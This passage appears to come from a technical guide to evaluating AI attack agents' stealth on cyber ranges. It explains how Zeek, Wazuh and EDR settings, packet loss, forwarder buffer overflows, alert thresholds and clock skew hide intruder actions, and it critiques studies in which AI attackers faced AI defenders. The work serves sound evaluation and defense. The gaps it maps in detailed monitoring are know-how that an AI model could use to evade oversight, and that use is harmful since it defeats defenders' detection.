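If an EDR product stops an intruder early, the intruder takes fewer actions that could give it away, which reduces n, the number of actions in the detection formula. Agent A from the chapter on unrecorded activity takes 11 actions, and a defender with complete records detects it with probability 0.91. If the product blocks the third action without raising an alert and the agent gives up, that probability falls to 0.49, even if the blocked action leaves a record. The agent then looks stealthier because the product stopped it.

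Prinos and Brush encountered an extreme form of this problem. In their early trials, Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions before they could produce telemetry, so several consecutive tests yielded almost no records. An evaluator who looked only at the number of records could have mistaken these failed attacks for stealthy ones.

Blocking can also make an agent more visible, because the block may raise an alert or the agent may retry the same action and leave hundreds of records. The net effect depends partly on how the agent responds to failure, so blocking may make one agent look stealthier than another when the two would otherwise look equally stealthy.

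Blocking also complicates the measurement of time to detection. If the product stops an agent without alerting anyone, the detection time is censored, as in any undetected run. The usual methods for censored data assume that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to the chance of detection. That assumption is doubtful when the same product both blocks and detects, because it probably blocks conspicuous actions first.

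Product testers avoid much of this by turning prevention off. AV-Comparatives (2025) introduced a test in detection-only mode to examine steps that a product would normally block. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) used the same approach to assess all 14 steps of an attack consistently.

Some alerts depend on blocking, so detection-only mode can remove alerts that defenders would normally receive. Microsoft's rule against programs that arrive by email, for example, raises an EDR alert in block mode but not in audit mode. Turning prevention off can also let the agent continue further than it could on a protected network. An evaluator needs detection-only runs to see how visible the whole attack is, but should also run the product in block mode to see how much warning defenders would get.

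## Network capture with Zeek

The sensors described so far run on the hosts that an intruder attacks, but Zeek usually runs on a separate machine, where it turns copies of network traffic into logs. It can therefore record a connection even if neither host involved logs anything. Zeek records only traffic that reaches its sensor, so a range that runs it may still miss all of an intruder's movement between internal hosts.

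### From packets to logs

Computers send data in packets, small blocks that each carry a sender's and a recipient's address. Zeek's *Architecture* describes an event engine that reduces a stream of packets to events. The engine groups packets into connections, and protocol analysers interpret what each connection carries. When a browser requests a web page, for example, the engine produces an event with the addresses, the requested page and the protocol version. The event doesn't indicate whether the page is dangerous.

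Scripts then process the events. One script writes a line to the web log, and others count events across hosts or raise alerts, called notices in Zeek. All of Zeek's default output comes from scripts, so two sensors that receive the same packets can write different logs.

| Log | What a line shows |
|---|---|
| conn.log | A connection's addresses, ports, duration and volume in each direction |
| dns.log | A host name that a machine looked up |
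| http.log | An unencrypted web request |
| ssl.log, x509.log | An encrypted session and the certificates exchanged |
| kerberos.log, ntlm.log | A Windows login over the network |
| smb_mapping.log, smb_files.log | A shared Windows folder that a host opened, and the files it opened or wrote there |
| dce_rpc.log | A request to a service on another Windows host, such as listing its users |
| files.log, pe.log | A transferred file, and details of it if it is a Windows program |
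| notice.log | An alert from a script |

Each connection has an identifier that also appears in the other logs, so an analyst can trace a file to the connection that carried it.

Full packet capture saves the packets themselves instead of a summary. Zeek's *SMB Logs (plus DCE-RPC, Kerberos, NTLM)*, which works through recorded attacks on a small Windows network, describes an intruder who scheduled a program to run on another host. Zeek's logs showed that one host had contacted the other's scheduling service, but not what it had requested. The saved packets contained the whole request, including the name of a password-stealing tool.

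Zeek's guide doesn't explain the gap in the logs. Zeek marked the connection as missing its opening packets, so a likely cause is that the capture began too late. The login and shared-folder lines that Zeek wrote for the guide's other cases are also missing.

The drawback of full capture is its size. A fully used link of one gigabit per second would fill about 10.8 terabytes a day. A cyber range carries much less traffic, and five hours at an average of 10 megabits per second would take up about 22 gigabytes. An evaluator can usually save that much and later run Zeek over the saved packets with other scripts.

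Suricata, by contrast, is a signature system. It compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks and raises an alert when something matches. It can also write protocol logs, but if a range keeps only the alerts, an undetected run leaves no evidence of whether the attack traffic reached the sensor.

Suricata's signatures often refer to an "external" and a "home" network. Security Onion defines "external" as any address by default, so that signatures for attacks from outside also match traffic between internal hosts. If a range's operators define it as everything except the home network, those signatures cannot match traffic from an agent that is already inside. Zeek has a comparable setting for local networks. According to its reference for conn.log, the fields that show whether each end of a connection is local stay empty if nobody has defined those networks. A rule that uses those fields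 to find internal connections would never fire.

### Where the sensor gets its traffic

Organisations often place a sensor at the internet edge, where a few links carry all traffic entering or leaving the network. A sensor there does not record a workstation's connection to a file server in the same building. A sensor between internal segments, the sections into which administrators divide a network, would record that connection if it crossed from one segment to another. If both hosts are on the same segment, the switch passes packets directly between them, so the packets can be captured only at that switch or at one of the two hosts.

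On a range that otherwise records only process launches, a Zeek sensor at the network edge would not make agent B from the earlier example any easier to detect, because the agent's connections are all internal. A sensor that received all internal traffic would raise the probability of detection from 0.36 to 0.96.

The copies come from either a mirror port, which is a switch port that repeats the traffic of other ports, or a tap, which is a device inserted into the cable. A one-gigabit link carries up to one gigabit per second in each direction, so a one-gigabit mirror port copying both directions may receive twice as much traffic as it can send. Active Countermeasures' *Packet Loss, or “Why Is My Sniffer Dropping Packets?”* notes that a tap with a single output can have the same problem, while more expensive taps avoid it by having a separate output for each direction.

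Most cyber ranges consist of virtual machines, which makes internal traffic particularly easy to miss. Two virtual machines on one physical server exchange packets through a software switch inside that server, so the packets never pass a physical tap or mirror port. To capture them, the operators have to set up mirroring on the software switch itself. Without mirroring, the switch normally delivers a packet only to the machine it is addressed to, so Zeek on a third virtual machine records only that machine's own traffic and broadcasts, which is enough to make its logs look normal.

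Public cloud customers cannot reach the switch, so they depend on the provider's mirroring service or on software that copies traffic from each host. These copies commonly arrive wrapped in other packets, and the sensor has to unwrap them before analyzing them. The features prepared for Zeek 9.0 include a new way to read wrapped traffic that arrives over UDP, a connectionless protocol (Kreibich, 2026, *Zeek 9.0 Development Update*).

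### Scripts, timeouts and filters

Zeek's guide recommends an add-on package called BZAR to anyone new to Windows traffic. BZAR raises notices when file-sharing activity matches certain attack patterns. It raised 14 notices when one host copied a password-stealing program to another host's administrative share, a folder meant for administrators. It raised none when a host fetched the same program from such a share, although files.log recorded both transfers. A score based on notices would therefore miss the second transfer.

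In files.log, the line for the upload contains three hashes of the program, but the line for the download contains none. A detector that compares hashes with a list of known malware could therefore recognise the program only in the upload. To make Zeek hash every file, the operators must load a script.

Zeek updates change the logs too. In 2026 the Zeek newsletter announced that login data inside LDAP, the protocol Windows networks use for directory searches, would also appear in ntlm.log and kerberos.log. The same newsletter describes wider recognition of QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic.

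Timeouts affect when a record appears. Zeek normally writes a connection's line to conn.log once the connection has ended or has been silent for a set period (five minutes by default for TCP). If an agent keeps one connection open for three hours, the record may reach a detector that reads conn.log three hours late, which increases the time to detection. A connection that goes quiet for longer than the timeout and then resumes can appear as two connections.

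A capture filter makes the sensor discard certain packets before analysis, such as all traffic to a backup server. On a range, operators may want to filter out the traffic that controls the test. If they filter by the attacking machine's address, they also remove the attack traffic. Zeek records the filter in use in packet_filter.log, where an evaluator can check it.

### One file copy and three sensors

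The upload in Zeek's guide is a real recorded session, so we can list what a well-placed sensor would log. The host at 192.168.10.31 copies a program of about 800 kilobytes to 192.168.10.30 in just over a second. The table compares an edge sensor, an internal sensor that receives every packet, and an internal sensor that loses a packet from the middle of the file. The last column is an estimate based on Zeek's documentation, not a test result.

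| Log | Edge | Internal, complete | Internal, one packet lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| conn.log | Nothing | 1 line: both addresses, port 445, 814,051 bytes sent, no missed bytes | 1 line, with missed bytes and a mark for the gap |
| kerberos.log | Nothing | 1 line: the connection used a Windows login | The same line |
| smb_mapping.log | Nothing | 1 line: the administrative share | The same line |
| smb_files.log | Nothing | 9 lines: the program's name, opened and written | Lines up to the gap, perhaps more |
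| files.log | Nothing | 1 line: a Windows program, with three hashes | 1 line, with missing bytes and no hashes |
| pe.log | Nothing | 1 line: the program's internal details | The same line, if the start of the file arrived |
| notice.log | Nothing | 14 notices from BZAR | Probably fewer |

The edge sensor records nothing because both hosts are internal. The sensor that loses a packet still records the connection, but the protocol detail may be incomplete. In the detection formula, this loss mostly lowers f, the chance that a rule fires on a record, because rules for file names or hashes have less data to match. A rule that needs only the two addresses and the port still works.

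A single lost packet matters because the sensor cannot recover it. The receiving host got the packet, so the sender does not retransmit it. A file of this size takes about 550 packets of ordinary length. If a sensor lost 0.1% of packets at random, it would receive all 550 only 58% of the time, and at a loss of 1%, only 0.4% of the time. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which leave more files intact than this calculation suggests but badly damage others.

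### How Zeek measures its own losses

Zeek can estimate its losses from TCP acknowledgements, which receivers send for data that has arrived. If Zeek finds an acknowledgement for data that never reached the sensor, it counts a gap. By default, it writes the number of gaps and acknowledgements to capture_loss.log every 15 minutes. In an example from Zeek's *capture_loss.log and reporter.log*, 41 gaps among 9,944 acknowledgements give a `percent_lost` of 0.412, which is already a percentage. The guide describes this loss as tolerable. That is reasonable for a general picture of the traffic, but the calculation above suggests that the loss may be too high for file hashes.

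An average can also hide short failures. *capture_loss vs. pkts_dropped vs. missed_bytes*, a post on Zeek's user forum, describes five sensors whose loss averaged below 1% but spiked to 50–70%. Increasing the memory buffer from 128 megabytes to 2 gigabytes removed the loss. An evaluator should therefore check the worst interval during a run as well as the average.

The figure does not show where packets disappeared. A reply to Maji's question in *Regarding bro capture_loss* (Bro is Zeek's former name) compares it to a car's "check engine" light and recommends looking at the missed bytes in conn.log, which identify the connections that lost data. According to Zeek's reference, a nonzero count will normally make protocol analysis fail for that connection, though some analysis may have finished before the gap.

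In *Missing Alerts?*, Purzyński (2019) suggests finding where packets were lost by reading capture_loss.log together with stats.log, which counts the packets dropped by the sensor's own machine. If capture_loss.log shows gaps and stats.log shows no drops, the packets were probably lost earlier, for example at an overloaded mirror port. Suricata's drop count can also miss losses. The *Statistics* section of its manual gives an example with 78,093 drops among about 452 million packets, but notes that this figure excludes packets dropped by the network card.

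Bad checksums can look like packet loss even when every packet arrives. A checksum is a number that lets the recipient check a packet for damage. Many computers leave its calculation to the network card, so a program that captures packets on the sending machine gets them before the checksum is correct. This is common on virtual machines, where packets may never pass through a physical card. Zeek ignores packets with wrong checksums by default. The letter "c" in the history field of conn.log marks the problem, and operators can fix it by telling Zeek not to verify checksums.

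These measures cannot reveal a connection that the sensor missed entirely. Zeek finds no gap if neither the data nor the acknowledgement reaches the sensor. A sensor at the internet edge can therefore report 0% loss for a run in which the agent moved only between internal hosts. Sending a harmless file between each pair of segments, and between two hosts on the same segment, then checking that Zeek logged each transfer, is a better test of coverage than any loss counter.

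### Measured effects of loss and sampling on detection

To save capacity, some networks pass only a sample of packets to Zeek, such as one in 100. If each packet has a probability s of being sampled, a connection of n packets leaves some trace with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At one in 100, a connection of 100 packets leaves a trace 63% of the time, and a single-packet probe leaves one 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore more likely to miss the short connections typical of a scan than longer ones.

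*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) measured the effect of sampling by running detectors on complete packet records from the backbone of a large internet provider, then on samples of those records. One detector looked for sudden changes in volume and found 21 in the complete 17-hour record.

| Sampling method | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
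| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random whole connections | 21 | 18 | 13 |

For a fair comparison, the researchers set both methods to retain about the same number of connections. Choosing whole connections worked much better, but it needs far more memory and processing power, so the researchers doubted it would spread.

The researchers also tested a detector for port scans, in which an intruder tries many addresses or ports to see which respond. It found 79.6% of known scanners in the complete record and 45.6% when it received one packet in 500. At one packet in 10, it found slightly more scanners than in the complete record (about 81%), but false positives tripled. The detector treats a connection with only an opening packet as a failed attempt, and sampling had removed all but the opening packet from many ordinary connections. A sensor that misses packets can therefore produce alerts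 that the intruder did not cause, and an AI intruder would look less stealthy if the evaluator did not check those alerts against the ground truth.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* (2007), a Sandia National Laboratories study, ran Snort, a signature system like Suricata, on complete and sampled data. Snort's performance fell considerably even when one packet in five remained. *Where to Sample* (2024) tested a learned detector called HyperVision on 69 attacks. As sampling discarded more traffic, its results approached random guessing. A second system, which calculated its statistics before sampling, had a fairly stable median result, though results varied a lot between attacks.

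*OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) used Zeek to recognise connections made through OpenVPN, an encrypted tunnel. It tested the effect of packet loss by making Zeek ignore between 1% and 80% of packets at random, and the results changed noticeably only above 10%. *Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection* (2018) found no effect of packet loss in 30-minute tests of Suricata, which analysed about 1 gigabit per second and dropped the rest. At 7 gigabits per second it would have dropped about 86% of the traffic, yet its detection rate did not depend on throughput. Perhaps the test attacks consisted of so many packets that the remaining seventh was enough to match a signature.

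These results are consistent if the effect of packet loss depends on which packets a detector needs. A detector can still recognize a pattern that repeats over many packets after losing a good deal of them. But it needs every packet of a file to compute the file's hash, and it misses a single-packet probe if that packet is lost. The older studies used backbone traffic, so their percentages do not apply to a 20-host range, where sampling is unnecessary.

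Overload is the more realistic danger on a range. *Improving the Accuracy of Network Intrusion Detection Systems Under Load*, by Papadogiannakis, Polychronakis and Markatos, describes how sudden bursts of traffic can exceed a detector's capacity. The capture software then drops packets before they reach the detector, and attacks go unnoticed. As with the Linux collectors, a fast-scanning agent may cause such a burst itself, and comparing it with a slower agent would then understate the difference between them.

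### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a connection, but Zeek still records its addresses, ports, start time, duration and number of bytes. Packet sizes and timing also remain visible, and *SparseIDS* (2020) describes how detection research has turned to these features as encryption has spread. The OpenVPN experiment shows that these features can be enough to identify the protocol. For encrypted web traffic, ssl.log often contains the server's name too, because the browser usually sends it before encryption begins.

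Windows protocols may encrypt only part of an exchange. In another case from the Zeek guide, an intruder used PsExec, an administration tool that runs programs on other hosts. The details of each request were encrypted, but dce_rpc.log still listed the operations by name, including those that created and started a service. From these operations and an unencrypted file copy, BZAR raised eight notices.

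If the file sharing had been encrypted as well, the logs would not have shown the shared folder, file name or hashes, and BZAR's rule for administrative shares would have had nothing to match. A range with unencrypted file sharing therefore gives network detectors an advantage they would lack in an organisation that encrypts it. An evaluator who controls the range can sometimes supply Zeek with decryption keys, and Zeek's manual has a chapter on doing this for TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic. Detection results from decrypted traffic apply only to defenders who also decrypt it.

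### Checking host records against the network

Network records are most useful to an evaluator as a second account of events. An intruder with administrator rights on a host can stop its sensors or delete its logs, but this does not change what a separate machine has already recorded. Zeek can confirm that two hosts communicated, when they did, and how much data they exchanged. If the traffic is unencrypted, Zeek may also record the user name from a Windows login and the hash of a transferred file.

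Zeek cannot identify the process that opened a connection, but Sysmon can if it is configured to log network events. The evaluator can match the two tools' records by address, port and time if the clocks agree. Activity that stays within one host leaves no network record, which is partly why network records provided evidence of far fewer attack actions than endpoint records in *APTInvestBench*.

For ground truth, the evaluator can save all packets at the software switches and withhold them from the defender. If a connection appears in those packets but not in the defender's conn.log, the sensor missed it because of its placement, its filter or packet loss.

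## Collection, forwarding and storage between sensor and detector

A sensor can write a complete record that the detector never receives. Records pass through forwarding software, a parser and a store on the way to the detector, and each has its own settings. In the detection formula, a loss at any of these points lowers d, the probability that a record reaches the detector in time, and the intruder then looks as stealthy as if the sensor had been off.

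Wazuh is a free security platform that several AI experiments use as their SIEM. A program on each host reads the logs and sends events to a central server, which checks them against rules and raises alerts. Wazuh calls this program an agent, but we call it a forwarder to avoid confusion with the AI agents under test. The defaults below are for Wazuh 4.x, which a reply in *Request for Information Regarding Wazuh Version 5 Capabilities and Official Release Details* still recommended for production in August 2026, when version 5 was in beta.

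### Hosts and log channels

A host without a forwarder sends nothing to the server unless it has another route. Wazuh's *How it works* explains that the server also accepts syslog, a common format for log messages, from devices that cannot run the forwarder. Someone has to set this up on each device, and the messages contain only what the device logs. They can travel over UDP, which does not resend lost messages.

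Suppose agent B from the earlier example logs in to 12 hosts, each host records the login, and a rule catches each forwarded record with probability 0.2. If all 12 hosts have forwarders, the defender detects the agent with probability 0.93. If only six do, the probability falls to 0.74. More runs would not correct this figure, just as they would not correct for a missing event class.

On a host that does have a forwarder, the next setting is the list of channels, the separate logs into which Windows sorts its events. According to Wazuh's *How to collect Windows logs*, the forwarder reads the System, Security and Application channels by default. Sysmon's channel is not among them, so an administrator has to add it to the forwarder's configuration file. Wazuh's *Event logging* gives the necessary lines:

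```xml
<localfile>
  <location>Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon/Operational</location>
  <log_format>eventchannel</log_format>
</localfile>
```

Sysmon's records stay on the host until someone adds their channel to the forwarder's configuration and restarts the forwarder, whichever Sysmon template is in use. The table in Wazuh's *Configuring log collection for different operating systems* shows that PowerShell's script block records and Microsoft Defender's log are also outside the three channels forwarded by default.

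This omission is easy to overlook because Wazuh comes with detection rules for Sysmon. An evaluator who inspects the server will find those rules active, although no Sysmon records reach them. Other products have similar defaults. The sample configuration in Elastic's *Configure Winlogbeat*, the manual for another forwarder, lists the same three channels. Logpoint's *Windows Event Log Collection*, however, makes Sysmon a required step because the company's Windows alerts do not work correctly without it.

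### Events that the forwarder drops

The forwarder can also filter events within a channel. *How to ignore system log event ID 4658*, a thread on Wazuh's mailing list, reproduces a default configuration that excludes 13 event types from the Security log. Most concern access to files and other objects, or network traffic that Windows allowed or blocked.

These exclusions can cancel an audit policy. In the payroll example from the chapter on Windows auditing, Windows would record that a program read the file, and the forwarder would discard the record. An AI agent that spends hours searching folders for passwords would be no more visible than if auditing were off. The same applies to auditing network connections.

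In *Generating alerts for windows event IDs* (Cézar, 2022), a user had configured collection of certain Security events and could not work out why they raised no alerts. The first suggestion was to check whether the forwarder's configuration excluded them. The exclusions may differ between versions, so a saved copy of each host's configuration file is better evidence than the manual.

Splunk's forwarder lets administrators list either the events to drop or the events to send. Splunk notes that a drop list brings in more data but saves time during an investigation, because fewer events are missing. A send list is riskier for an evaluation, because the forwarder drops any type of event that administrators forgot to include.

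A forwarder may also drop events because it cannot keep up. Wazuh's *Anti-flooding mechanism* describes a forwarder that holds up to 5,000 events in a buffer and sends the server at most 500 per second. Once the buffer is full, the forwarder drops new events. If a fast scan makes a host produce 2,000 events per second for ten seconds, the buffer gains 1,500 events per second and fills after 3.3 seconds. Of the 20,000 events, the forwarder sends 5,000 during the burst and 5,000 afterwards from the buffer, and the other 10,000 are lost. If the intruder's most revealing action happens after the buffer fills but before the burst ends, its record has only a one in four chance of reaching the server.

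Wazuh's *Survive a log flood* exercise deliberately triggers such an overflow. The server showed only 8,306 of the flooded events, and some were apparently lost, according to the exercise. Wazuh raises its own alerts at several stages of a flood, so an evaluator can check whether one happened during a run.

The server's processing rate is also limited. A reply in *How Can I Improve Wazuh Cluster* estimates that a server with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory handles about 5,000 events per second. Twenty hosts each sending at the maximum rate would produce twice that. The server records the number of events it drops in the `events_dropped` field, which an evaluator can read before and after a run.

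### Parsing and schemas

The server has to split each incoming event into fields before rules can use it. Wazuh's *Data analysis* calls the components that do this decoders. If a decoder fails to extract a field or gives it an unexpected name, the rule does not fire even though the record is present. For example, Wazuh stores the parent program from a Sysmon record in a field called `parentImage`, whereas Elastic's naming standard calls it `process.parent.executable`. A calculator rule written for Elastic's name would not match Wazuh's version of the record.

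*Beyond Collection*, mentioned in the chapter on Sysmon, compared three log-field standards, or schemas: Splunk's CIM, Elastic's ECS, and OCSF, which a group of vendors developed together. The researchers used exploits from the public toolkit Metasploit to run 50 attacks on vulnerable Linux software, then converted the resulting records to each schema. They looked for clear evidence of three phases: the exploit itself (initial access), commands running on the victim (client execution), and a connection back to the attacker (command and control). They also counted how many weaker signs of an attack survived the conversion.

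| Evidence in the converted logs | CIM | OCSF | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker signs that survived (of 743) | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| Clear evidence of initial access | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Clear evidence of client execution | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Clear evidence of command and control | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Clear evidence of all three phases | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The schemas differed somewhat in the weaker signs they kept, mainly because CIM requires more fields for web traffic. Their results for clear evidence were identical because they had the same gaps. None of them requires a field for the body of a POST request, which carries the submitted data, so 27 of the 40 attacks on web software left no clear evidence of initial access. The network logs summarised connections without recording their contents, so none of the ten attacks on other services left such evidence.

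The choice of schema therefore mattered less than what the logs contained. Switching from ECS to OCSF would not have made any more of the exploits visible, but recording request bodies could have. All three schemas allow optional fields for this, although request bodies may contain private data and take up space.

The share of attacks the study counts as detectable also depends on the definition of detection, rising from 20% if an evaluator requires evidence of the full chain to at least 90% if evidence of any one phase is enough. Time to detection would often be longer than the logs' overall coverage suggests, because the defender could not notice most attacks until the intruder was already running commands.

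These percentages measure whether evidence existed, not whether a detector would have found it. The tests included no normal background activity and no attempt at stealth. Most attacks also connected back on the same port, which probably made command and control easier to recognise than elsewhere.

### What the server stores

Wazuh gives each event a severity level based on the rules it matches. By default, the server logs an alert only at level 3 or higher, according to Wazuh's *Defining an alert level threshold*. An administrator can set the threshold anywhere from 1 to 16, and the manual's example raises it to 6. A sample rule elsewhere in the manual assigns level 3 to newly installed software. With the threshold at 6, an intruder could install a program without adding to the alert count, even though the server received the record and the rule matched.

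Wazuh normally discards events that match no rule. It can archive every event it receives, but both archive options, `logall` and `logall_json`, are off by default to save storage. To make archived events searchable, an administrator has to turn on `logall_json` and enable archives in Filebeat, the program that passes files to the search index. The manual page that describes this default is easy to misread because it also states that the server stores all events, whether or not they trigger a rule.

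With the default settings, an evaluator who finds no trace of an action on the server cannot tell whether the record failed to arrive or arrived but matched no rule. The evaluator also cannot replay the events, because the server keeps only those that raised an alert.

A cyber range needs only modest storage to keep everything. Sample Sysmon records in Wazuh's manual are roughly 3,000 characters long. If 20 hosts each send ten such records per second, a run of five and a half hours produces about 12 GB before compression. A company with 10,000 hosts has a much stronger reason to leave the archive off.

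Two ranges that both run Wazuh can index different logs. Logging Made Easy, a free package from CISA, includes Wazuh but indexes all logs and detections by default, according to CISA's *ElastAlert2 Rule Writing*. In version 5 of Wazuh, the server now sends parsed events to the index first, and detectors then search them at set intervals, according to the newer edition of Wazuh's *Data analysis*. Indexing events first makes it easier to tell whether a record or a rule is missing. In a reply to jack (2026), in *Wazuh 5.0.0 Beta4*, another user reports that a record of a newly connected USB device appeared in the index but might not appear among the detections without a matching rule.

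### How long a log lasts

Windows logs have a maximum size, and by default new records overwrite the oldest ones once a log is full. The time a log covers is its size divided by the volume of new records:

hours covered = log size / (records per second × record size × 3,600)

The following figures assume 2 KB per record.

| Log size | 1 record per second | 10 per second | 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
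| 20 MB | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 100 MB | 14 hours | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 GB | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |

Overwriting old records does little harm while a forwarder copies records as they appear, but it matters if the forwarder loses its connection or the evaluator collects the logs from the hosts after the run. With a 100 MB log and ten records per second, only the last 1.4 hours of a five-and-a-half-hour run remain on the host. The records of the intruder's entry into the network are gone, and relying on the earliest surviving evidence may make detection look much later than it could have been.

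More detailed logging makes this worse unless the administrator also enlarges the log. If an added event class triples the volume of events, a log that covered 14 hours covers less than five. A more detailed Sysmon template could therefore leave an evaluator with less evidence of how an attack began.

On the server, Wazuh compresses its log files daily and does not delete them automatically. The search index may have a separate retention period. Upgrading can also make old runs inaccessible, since version 5 does not import indexed data from version 4.

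### Records that arrive late

A record that arrives after a detector has searched the relevant period may never raise an alert. Elastic's *Disable Windows Event and Security Logs Using Built-in Tools* describes a rule that looks for intruders' attempts to interfere with logging. The rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes.

If the search selects records by event time, at least one run will include any record that arrives within four minutes of the event, and no run will include a record that arrives more than nine minutes late. Between these limits, the result depends on when the event happened relative to the search schedule. For example, a record that arrives six minutes late has a 60% chance of being found.

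Wazuh's buffer alone would not cause such a delay, because the forwarder can send 5,000 events in ten seconds. But Wazuh's *Configuration* says that files usually take 10 to 30 minutes to reach archive storage in its hosted service, so a defender who worked only from that archive would always see events late.

Late records can also make replay misleading. If an evaluator reruns the rule over the saved records the next day, every record is in place and the rule fires, even though the defender received no alert at the time. To reproduce what the defender could have noticed, the evaluator needs to know when each record arrived as well as when the event happened.

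### Clocks and matching windows

Evaluators often decide whether an alert belongs to the intruder by comparing its time with the times in the ground truth and accepting a match within some tolerance. This works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the attack log shows a command at 10:00:00, but the target's clock is 90 seconds slow and the target records the command at 9:58:30. A rule fires on that record. An evaluator using a one-minute tolerance finds no matching alert and counts the run as undetected, but would count the same run as detected with a five-minute tolerance.

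A wider tolerance also lets in unrelated alerts. The table assumes 100 false alerts a day at random times, spread evenly over 20 hosts.

| Tolerance in each direction | Real alert, 90 seconds off | Chance of a false match on any host | Chance of a false match on the same host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Missed | 13% | 0.7% |
| 5 minutes | Matched | 50% | 3% |
| 30 minutes | Matched | 98% | 19% |

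Requiring an alert to come from the same host as the action greatly reduces false matches, but the chance of at least one still grows with each action in a run. If an intruder takes 12 actions at well-separated times, a five-minute tolerance gives a 34% chance that at least one of them matches a false alert on the same host. An evaluator could then count that false alert as a detection.

*Beyond Collection* also assigned logs to attacks by host name and time. Clock differences probably mattered little there, because containers normally share the clock of the machine they run on. Virtual machines are more prone to clock errors, because restoring one from a snapshot can leave its clock behind until it synchronises. A large enough error can also make a forwarder skip records. For example, Elastic's sample configuration ignores Application events older than 72 hours. If a machine's clock ran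 four days slow and was then corrected, the forwarder would skip any events it had not yet read, because their timestamps would be too old.

A single record may contain more than one time. In a sample network record in Wazuh's manual, Sysmon's time for the connection is about nine hours later than the time at which Windows supposedly logged it. The record also contains two different destination addresses, so someone probably edited it for publication. The times in a real record can still differ for other reasons, such as time zone confusion or the hourly throttling in Microsoft's EDR product.

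Measuring the clock error is safer than widening the tolerance. An evaluator can trigger a harmless event on every host at a known moment, compare the recorded times, and correct each host's records by the difference. Also matching on content, such as the program's name or command line, rules out most of the remaining false matches.

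## What published AI stealth results say about their logging

Readers usually cannot inspect the range behind a published stealth result, so they rely on the publication for the settings that affected it. Balassone and colleagues and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* both measured how long an AI defender took to notice an AI attacker. Both name the monitoring products on their ranges but give almost none of the settings that determined which events those products received. Dawson and Wood's score does not depend on such settings, because judges read the agent's own transcript, but it does not measure detection.

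### The shared ranges

The two studies with live defenders come largely from the same team at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and use the same two ranges from the commercial provider CYBER RANGES. The enterprise range models a technology company, with about 20 hosts in seven network segments. The military range models a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 hosts in six segments. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every run on these ranges that had an AI defender. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, Alias Robotics' own model of about 30 billion parameters. Both papers declare no competing interests, although the company has a stake in how well its model does.

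Wazuh was the SIEM on both ranges, and Elasticsearch stored and searched its data. The defenders could also use Velociraptor, which can search the computers it manages and run commands on them, and Arkime, which stores network packets. On the enterprise range, the Wazuh server was version 4.3.10 and had forwarders on "all eight managed endpoints". The true coverage is hard to determine. Eight of about 20 hosts is 40%, but Balassone and colleagues describe one run with 12 compromised hosts as a 100% compromise, which would put the coverage at two thirds. Neither paper lists the eight hosts. Attackers often entered through the edge firewall, and if it had no forwarder and sent no syslog messages, Wazuh received none of the firewall's records of the break-in.

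On the military range, forwarders ran on all endpoints. The papers do not state for either range which log channels the forwarders read, what the Windows audit policy was, whether Sysmon was installed, or which Wazuh rules were active. The appendices to Balassone and colleagues' paper contain technique lists and prompts but none of these settings.

The defenders had more warning than a real security team usually gets. They knew from their instructions that an attacker would soon arrive, and they had 30 minutes to inspect and harden the network first. The ranges also contained malware and other traces of simulated earlier intrusions. The head start was meant to let the defenders separate these traces from the new attacker's, but if they missed some, a later alert about an old trace could be mistaken for detection of the new attacker.

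### What the defenders reacted to

Balassone and colleagues list a main trigger for each of their 13 timed detections. The table groups the detections by the kind of record the trigger needed.

| Listed trigger | Detections | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing or unusual logins | 5 | Login records |
| "Wazuh alerts", some with a severity level | 4 | Not stated |
| A monitoring script | 2 | Not stated; the defender probably wrote the script |
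| Port probing or traffic analysis | 2 | Network traffic or connection logs |

Linux and recent versions of Windows record failed logins by default, so at least five of the detections would probably have happened under most logging configurations, provided that the forwarders sent those records. The listed triggers do not include process creation, registry changes or file access, the event classes whose logging depends most on an administrator's choices. The attackers generally guessed passwords and scanned the network early, so defenders could notice them before more detailed records mattered. The missing settings therefore cast less doubt on these detections than on the undetected runs. The settings could still have affected how long detection took, since a defender with more records might have noticed the attacker sooner.

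The defender model may have mattered too, since the same attacker can look stealthier against a weaker defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker in nine of its ten runs, and alias2-mini detected it in four of its seven runs with a usable result. This difference is weak evidence because, with so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time even if both defenders were equally good.

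Balassone and colleagues gave each attacker the persona of a known state hacking group. The prompt for APT29, a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence, specified "ultra-stealth" and a minimal forensic footprint, while the prompt for APT28, linked to Russian military intelligence, described an aggressive, fast-moving operator. On the enterprise range, defenders took longer to detect APT29 than APT28 (about two hours compared with 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, and 35 minutes compared with 8 for alias2-mini). On the military range, Opus 4.6 detected APT29 sooner, after 35 minutes compared with about 90 for APT28. APT29 was the only persona that defenders detected in all four of its runs. Each combination of range, persona and defender ran only once, so these results cannot show whether the request for stealth had any effect.

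The team's data collection adds further uncertainty. A language model read the execution logs of both agents and wrote a report on each run, which a human supervisor checked against the logs. The published prompt for these reports lists hosts, credentials, a timeline and attack techniques, but not the moment of detection. An agent's execution log also contains only the alerts that the agent looked up, so an alert that Wazuh raised but the defender never opened may appear in neither log. "Never detected" could therefore mean that Wazuh raised no alert or that it raised one that nobody read.

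### The undetected runs and the management tool

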